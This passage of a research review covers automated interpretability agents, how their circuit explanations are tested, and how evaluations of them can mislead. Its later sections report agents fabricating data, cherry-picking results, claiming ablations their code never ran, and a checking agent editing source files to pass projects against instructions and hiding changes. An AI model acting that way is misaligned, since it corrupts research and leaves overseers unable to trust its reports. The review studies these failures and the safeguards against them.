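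The nearest direct figure comes from another field. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts the settings of optimisation software, predicts what each change will do and records whether the results confirmed the prediction. An audit compared 60 of the agent's explanations with the logs and found that the evidence supported 45, contradicted nine and was too weak to judge the other six. The audit checked only whether the agent's conclusions followed from its evidence, so some of the 45 could still be wrong about the cause.

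To judge HyVE's tests, Khan and colleagues also ran a version that skipped validation and passed the first hypothesis straight to the final stages. The share of tasks described correctly fell by 3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 10 for Claude, 14 for Gemini and 1 for Qwen. Description quality fell by 0.01 to 0.07. The drops for GPT-5.4 and Qwen are too small to mean much, because GPT-5.4's task score varied with a standard deviation of 4 points in repeated runs on 31 circuits.

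Gemini's 14 points correspond to about 12 of the 84 circuits, so validation probably does correct mistakes for some models. But removing validation also takes away the chance to propose a second or third hypothesis, and the extra information about the network that the experiments provide. The comparison can't separate these benefits from the benefit of a correct verdict. Claude's score dropped 18 points without the observation stage, more than it dropped without validation.

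### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

HyVE's developers also tried it on a language model not trained to match a program. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) had studied how Llama-3-8B completes prompts such as "42 + 20 + 15 =" without writing out any steps. In roughly the first half of the layers, they replaced the activations at each position with an average over prompts that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. This removed any information the position held about the other numbers. They then let information reach the last position in only two of the 32 layers. The restricted network still answered correctly on 99.5% of the prompts that the full network gets right, so the main calculation can take place at the last position.

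This showed where the computation happens but not what individual components do. Khan and colleagues therefore chose ten components and determined their reference roles by running their own interventions on 99 prompts, all of which the intact model answers correctly. We call the three numbers A, B and C.

| Component | Reference role | Accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 21 | Brings A to the last position | 19.2% |
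| Layer 15, head 13 | Brings B | 37.4% |
| Layer 15, head 3 | Brings C | 74.7% |
| Layer 15, head 31 | Backup for C | 98.0% alone, 41.4% with head 3 also ablated |
| Layer 16, head 1 | Second backup for C | No drop alone, 12.1% with both of the other C heads ablated |
| Layer 20, MLP | Prepares information for the calculation | 73.7% |
| Two later MLPs and two later heads | Outputs resemble the answer, but the model can do without them | 99–100% |

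The last four components seem more important than they are, because the right answer often scores highly when an experimenter converts their outputs directly into scores for each token. The MLP in the final layer gives the strongest signal, with the answer among its top five tokens on 57% of prompts, yet ablating it lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. It also gives high scores to A, B, C and the sum of any two of them, so its signal isn't specific to the answer.

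Three people rated the agents' descriptions, and the majority decided.

| Model running HyVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark but was right about only one component here. Its typical error was to treat a signal that correlates with the answer as a cause of the answer. HyVE's test stage is meant to prevent this error. Ablating any one of the four decoys has almost no effect on accuracy, so a test should have refuted the claim that the model relies on that component.

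The loop succeeded in Claude's work on the second backup head. The head attends mostly to C, so Claude first hypothesised that it was the main route for C and predicted that ablating it would cause a large drop in accuracy. Accuracy did not drop, so Claude rejected the hypothesis. It then proposed that the head is a backup that matters only when the other two C heads are missing. Ablating all three together lowered accuracy much further, as predicted. The single ablation alone would have made the head look irrelevant because of self-repair.

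For the head that brings B, Claude made an even more specific prediction, that the model's wrong answers would cluster near A + C after the ablation. Such errors would be hard to explain if the head did something else. But the only evidence given for the verdict is that accuracy fell sharply and patching restored it, which would also be true of many other important heads. So a hypothesis can get credit for a specific prediction even if the recorded result confirms only the general part.

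The success with Claude is encouraging, and the models probably didn't rely on memory, because *All for One* came out after their reported training cut-offs. But ten components in one circuit are a small sample, and the team that built the agent also wrote the answer key. The key could also be incomplete, because the decoys might matter once other components are removed, as the second backup head does.

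### From a sentence to a prediction

An intervention yields a number, such as a drop in accuracy, and a sentence like "this head computes the running fraction" doesn't specify which numbers would count against it. Someone first has to derive a prediction from the sentence, and the test then applies to the prediction. In the letter-x network, the false claim that the head computes the fraction by attending mainly to x's leads to at least three predictions:

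- Ablating the head changes the output.
- The effect of the ablation varies with the fraction of x's.
- Replacing the head's attention weights with those from an input with x's in other places changes the output.

The first two are true and the third is false. An explainer that chooses either of the first two will pass the test, and its report of the experiment will be accurate.

In causal scrubbing the explanation determines the swaps, and in an interchange intervention it determines the expected output, so both leave less room for this choice. HyVE's explanations are in English, and the model that wrote the explanation also decides what the explanation predicts, which experiment to run and whether the result agrees.

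This can go wrong even when the explainer is honest. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models play a game from a 1960 psychology experiment. The player sees three numbers that follow a hidden rule, guesses the rule, and proposes three more numbers to find out whether they also follow the hidden rule. If the numbers are 2, 4, 6 and the player guesses "even numbers that go up by two", 8, 10, 12 will get a "yes" even if the rule is just "increasing numbers". Proposing 1, 2, 3 would reveal the mistake.

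All eleven models proposed more tests that fitted their current guess than tests that contradicted it. The models that did this less tended to find the rule more often. Tests that fit a guess can be useful for exposing a guess that is too broad, but most of the hidden rules in this game were broader than the guesses.

Jhaveri and colleagues changed the models' instructions, telling them either to try numbers with an opposite property or to look for two complementary rules at once. The average success rate rose from 42% to 56% among the six models that reason at length before answering, but barely changed for the other five. HyVE's instructions require a prediction of the result if the hypothesis is correct, but not if a rival explanation is correct. Adding the second prediction would be an easy improvement.

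Agents can also be too optimistic when they interpret results. In *You and Your Research Agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire reports that agents used in its own research presented weak results as meaningful and accepted an implausible 100% accuracy that came from a bug. Goodfire sometimes has a second model criticise the first one's work.

### Letting someone else choose the test

The obvious remedy is for someone other than the explainer to derive the predictions. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), an early example, tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for individual neurons in GPT-2 XL. The project that produced these explanations had scored each one by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations on ten pieces of text. Huang and colleagues wrote new tests for 300 explanations that had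 scored at least 0.8 out of 1. On average, a neuron responded to only 64% of the examples its explanation covered, and the explanation covered only half of the examples the neuron responded to.

They show how a half-wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000", but the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Five of the ten texts are ones that activate the neuron strongly, so they contain "2000". The other five are random. If a fraction $q$ of all texts contain "2001", the chance that the test includes at least one of them is

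$$1 - (1 - q)^5$$

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the original test would catch the error about 0.5% of the time. A tester who reads the explanation and deliberately tries "2001" would find it at once.

Huang and colleagues also tested the explanations by intervening on the neurons. If certain neurons represent years, copying their activations from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen for their GPT-4 explanations had no more effect than neurons chosen at random.

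An outside tester still has to interpret the sentence. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it is unclear whether that includes question marks. More than 30% of the explanations contained the vague phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues wrote that explanations "often need their own explanations". An explainer could defend a vague sentence against almost any result by saying that the tester had misunderstood it.

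When an explanation is split into separate claims, one successful prediction is less likely to be taken as evidence for all of them. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, split explanations this way for networks that play an open-world game. Their agent tests doubtful claims by changing the state of the game and checking whether the network acts differently, and it removes any claim that fails. A separate language model then reads the final explanation and predicts how the network will act in five new situations. These predictions were right 46% of the time, compared with 20% for the best earlier method and 18% when the agent reflected on its explanation without running such tests.

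Kim and colleagues point out that their scoring has a weakness because the five situations depend on the explanation being tested. An explanation that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests than one that describes a broad strategy. An explainer rewarded for passing could therefore learn to claim less, even with an independent tester.

Other systems restrict the explainer's choices without removing them:

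- The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), keeps several rival explanations of a feature inside a network and writes prompts to distinguish them. It scores every explanation on the same seven measures, so it can't pick a favourable one afterwards. But it still writes the prompts, and interventions don't count towards the ranking by default.
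- *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) describes an agent that derives narrower statistical hypotheses from a general one and combines the results in a way that limits false positives. This protects against chance, but only helps if the narrower hypotheses really follow from the general one.
- In the system that Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) present in *Mechanist*, a separate agent checks the experiments and repeats successful ones with other methods, data or models. In their case studies, the agent that ran the experiments and the one that checked them both used Claude Opus 4.7, although GPT-5.4 provided a further review.

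Repeating an experiment on new data can show that a result was due to chance, but the experiment still tests the same claim. For example, mean-ablating the averaging head on a thousand more inputs would still not show whether the head favours the x's.

Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a programming language instead. For the averaging head, a program would have to state the weight of each position, and anyone could run it to find out what should happen when the attention weights change. The explainer would then no longer decide what the explanation predicts. But it could still choose which activations represent the program's variables, and unrestricted mappings between activations and variables can make almost any algorithm appear to match a network.

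## An agent compared with published human explanations

Khan and colleagues could check most of HyVE's explanations against known programs. For circuits in ordinary language models, researchers usually compare an agent's explanations with those published by human researchers instead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, by Tal Haklay and colleagues (March 2026), examines how reliable it is to judge an agent by its agreement with those published explanations.

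### Six circuits and a multiple-choice judge

Haklay's team built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of six circuits that people had already explained. The published explanations group components that do the same job. The last column shows the score, calculated from those groups, that an explainer would get by putting every component in the largest group.

| Task | Model | Components | Groups | Share in the largest group |
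|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 | 22% |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 | 3 | 41% |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 | 63% |

The first circuit has 18 heads instead of 26 because the team left out the backup name movers. In the coloured-objects task, the model reads a list such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and has to give the pencil's colour. In entity tracking, it reads which item is in which box and then completes "Box F contains the".

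The agent studied one component at a time. It could look at attention patterns, patch activations between prompts of its own choosing, and use the *logit lens*, which converts a vector from the middle of the network into probabilities for the next token:

$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the vector, LN is the network's final normalisation step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that normally turns the final residual stream into logits. If $h$ is the residual stream after some layer, $p$ is roughly what the network would predict if it stopped there. If $h$ is the output of one head, $p$ shows which words that head promotes. The logit lens doesn't intervene on the network, so it can't show whether the network needs the head. The four decoys in Llama-3-8B looked important by the same kind of measurement.

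In each round, the agent read the latest results, wrote several competing hypotheses and requested new experiments. Its instructions required it to use patching. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

In one run, the agent studied a name mover head in GPT-2 small. In the first three prompts the agent described, the head put between 81% and 87% of its attention on the recipient's name. The agent considered five hypotheses, including that the head finds whoever isn't acting and that it attends to names early in the sentence. It then planned tests with other verbs, the names in the opposite order, and three people. It concluded that the head identifies the human recipient of an action and promotes that person's name.

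The agent's explanation is close to the head's published role, but it attributes to the head a selection that depends on other heads. According to Wang and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. An agent that studies each head separately can easily miss this. The agent also wrote that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", a claim that none of its experiments had tested.

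A second model, GPT-5, then compared each explanation with the published descriptions for that circuit and picked the closest. An explanation therefore counts as correct if it is closer to the right description than to the others, so the one above would probably pass despite its mistake. Matching is even easier for Greater-Than, because one group contains all the heads and the other all the MLPs. Claude also sorted the components into its own groups, and Haklay and colleagues scored these on whether GPT-5 matched their descriptions to the right published ones and whether they contained the same components as the published groups.

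The agent scored fairly high on all three measures but usually fell short of a perfect match. A much simpler baseline did about as well. For the baseline, the team ran the same tools in advance on ten prompts, patched from randomly chosen prompts, and asked Claude to explain each component in a single pass.

The experiments that the agent designed for itself made no clear difference to its score. Haklay and colleagues think this is because the score doesn't measure how careful the work was. For example, the agent checked whether its account of an attention head still held in sentences where a company sends a proposal to a client. The one-pass system could not have done that, but GPT-5 scored only the final descriptions. Alternatively, neither system may have needed the experiments much.

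### Remembered and guessed explanations

When the team asked Claude to describe the indirect-object circuit without tools or web access, it listed all three name movers, all four S-inhibition heads and all four induction heads by layer and number. It made some mistakes, such as naming two extra duplicate-token heads. GPT-5, the judge, described the circuit less accurately from memory.

Claude could largely recite a published circuit, but the evaluation gave little sign of this. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms, although one from the one-pass system called a head a "name mover". Both systems also made errors on that circuit. Someone checking for perfect scores or borrowed vocabulary would probably have concluded that Claude was working from the evidence.

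In the entity-tracking task, Claude said every time that it didn't know the published circuit, but it often described something similar, in which attention heads link each item to its box, find the box in the question, and copy the item. A model can come up with this account without running an experiment, because any network that answers correctly has to find the right box and retrieve what is in it.

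A remembered explanation can still be true, and a reliable intervention test would work equally well on a remembered explanation and an original one. For example, an agent at Goodfire was asked to find interesting features in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and picked out one that responds to the genes for ribosomal RNA. Researchers had already published that feature. Even if the agent remembered it, its plot showed the feature responding in the right places, so the finding holds. But if the agent may have remembered the experts' explanations of six famous circuits, matching them is weaker evidence that it will be right about a circuit nobody has studied, which is what the comparison is meant to predict.

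### Adding noise to the evidence

To find out whether Claude was using its evidence on the indirect-object task, Haklay and colleagues corrupted it. They shuffled the numbers that each tool returned and mixed them with the real ones:

$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{real result} + \alpha\times\text{shuffled result}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ Claude saw the real results, and at $\alpha = 1$ it saw only shuffled ones. Both systems did much worse once $\alpha$ rose above 0.7. A system that ignored the results and recited the paper would have scored the same at every $\alpha$, so memory alone can't account for their scores.

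Below that level, the scores hardly changed. Memory might have filled the gaps, but the real pattern may also have remained visible. Suppose a head puts 0.86 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.01 on each of 14 other tokens, and the shuffle moves the 0.86 to "store". At $\alpha = 0.7$, "Mary" gets

$$0.3\times 0.86 + 0.7\times 0.01 \approx 0.27$$

and "store" gets about 0.61. On this prompt alone the result is misleading. But if the shuffle puts the false peak on a different word each time, ten prompts will show a recurring smaller peak on the recipient's name, and a careful reader could work out what the head does. Haklay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations.

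The drop at high noise is also weaker evidence than it seems. Shuffling replaces real information with false information, much as resampling does inside a network. Claude had instructions to base its conclusions only on the experimental results, so it may follow them even when they clearly contradict what it remembers, and its score would then fall. The lower score doesn't show whether Claude relied on the results or its memory when the two agreed. Giving Claude the prompts and the head's number but no results would measure more directly how well it can score from memory and guesswork.

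### When the experts may be wrong

Even an agent with no memory of the literature could lose points for a correct answer that disagrees with the published explanation. The published explanation of the Pythia-160M circuit, for example, labels one head a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

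That is still far more often than one would expect if the head ignored position, so the label has some basis. The head behaves this way fairly often, and the agent's and the experts' explanations can reasonably differ on whether that is its role.

The entity-tracking circuit has a similar problem on a larger scale. Its discoverers described 40 of its heads as "value fetchers", which attend to the item in the right box and copy it. The team re-tested them on 500 examples, and only 12 attended most strongly to the correct item more than half the time. One of the others did so in just 17% of examples, and in 66% the word it promoted most was an item from the wrong box. The label may still suit the group, since the heads' outputs add up, but an agent that accurately described that one head by itself would probably be marked wrong.

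### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a score that needs no published explanation. If two heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should hardly change the network's output. This is also an intervention test, but it changes the weights instead of the activations.

A head has two sets of weights that can be exchanged separately. The query and key weights (KQ) determine where it attends, and the value and output weights (OV) determine what information it writes to the residual stream. For each exchange, the team measured how far the network's next-token probabilities moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). This is a symmetric relative of KL divergence that compares each distribution with the average of the two:

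$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is then

$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

GPT-2's name movers and negative name movers show why both the KQ and OV weights matter. These heads attend to the same names but have opposite effects on the logits, so exchanging only their KQ weights should change the logits little, while exchanging their OV weights should change them a lot.

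The team measured every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 prompts and turned the distances into a *silhouette score* for each grouping. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A head with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$ scores 0.5. Zero means that the head is as close to another group as to its own, and a negative score means that it is closer to the other one. The table gives averages over all the heads in a circuit. (Greater-Than is missing because its heads form a single published group.)

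| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

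The experts' groups scored higher than random ones on every task, which suggests that the distance is meaningful. The agent's groups also beat random ones, but on average they were clearly worse than the experts' on three of the five tasks. Its best grouping on the acronym task scored almost twice as high as the experts', but that was the best of 15 attempts at sorting eight heads, so luck could explain much of the gap. Groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the published ones in four of the five tasks, but there was no such relationship for Pythia-160M.

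The silhouette score tests only the agent's claim that certain heads belong together, not its descriptions of them. If the agent swapped its descriptions of the name movers and the induction heads, or claimed that both groups detect punctuation, the score would stay the same. An untrusted explainer could therefore submit an accurate grouping with false descriptions without lowering its score.

The score may also be an unreliable test of grouping. Even the experts' groups scored only 0.02 on coloured objects. Perhaps those groups are poor, but the heads said to copy the colour are spread from layer 10 to layer 21, and weights that work with the residual stream at one layer may fail at another even if the heads do the same job. The score can also be too high, because two heads that barely affect the output will look interchangeable whatever they do, and self-repair can make heads seem less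 influential than they are. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

### Checking the experiments themselves

Comparing an agent's conclusions with those of experts or with the network's own weights doesn't test whether the agent's experiments support what it wrote. Agents that write software can check their code by running a test suite. Mark Bissell and colleagues at Goodfire point out that research has no equivalent check, and that agents tend to be optimistic without one. Agents that couldn't get a dataset sometimes made up data showing the trend they expected. Others based a write-up on the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result.

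Goodfire also likes to run several agents on the same question and counts agreement between them as replication. This protects reasonably well against a bug in one agent's work, but much less against a shared error, because copies of one model were trained on the same literature and probably tend to make the same mistakes.

Bai and colleagues built an agent that evaluates interpretability research by re-running it, not only by reading the report. The agent checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the code runs and reproduces the same numbers, and whether the findings carry over to new data or models. They tested it on 30 projects. People wrote ten of these, and agents produced the other 20, ten by replicating published work and ten by pursuing open-ended questions. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one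 on coherence.

One agent tried to replicate the indirect-object circuit. Its circuit kept −4.2% of the network's logit difference, which means that on average the circuit gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit. The agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it remembered the published result. If so, the agent relied more on memory than on the evidence, whereas the evidence seemed to matter more in the noise test. In another project, ablating the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components, but the agent still claimed that the circuit was important.

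Both of those reports at least included the number that contradicted them. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an earlier account of the project, describes agents that claimed to have run ablations although their code contained none. Someone reading only the report could not have known this. The project's checking agent agreed with human experts above 80% of the time, but agreement fell to about 45% when it could see only the report, or could read the code but not run it.

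With full access, the checking agent found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts had found, and 51 more that they hadn't. Some of the 51 are certainly real, such as results that changed when the agent re-ran the code. But the team ran the agent three times and counted an item as failed if any run failed it. If each run wrongly failed a sound item 5% of the time, and the runs were independent, the combined verdict would be wrong

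$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

of the time. The experts, who were three of the paper's authors, rated the agent's assessments highly, but only one of them reviewed each project.

The 20 failures that only the experts found mostly concerned interpretation. In a project on how models handle instructions in several languages, the report gave +0.13 as a neuron's average effect across the whole task, but an expert noticed that the figure came from translation alone.

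The checking agent was also sometimes too generous. In early runs it edited the projects' source files to justify a pass, although it had been told not to. When told to copy and run the original code exactly, it occasionally changed the copy without reporting the change. Stricter instructions removed most of this behaviour. The team also restricted the agent's access to the files and used version control to detect edits, so they didn't have to rely on the agent to follow its instructions.
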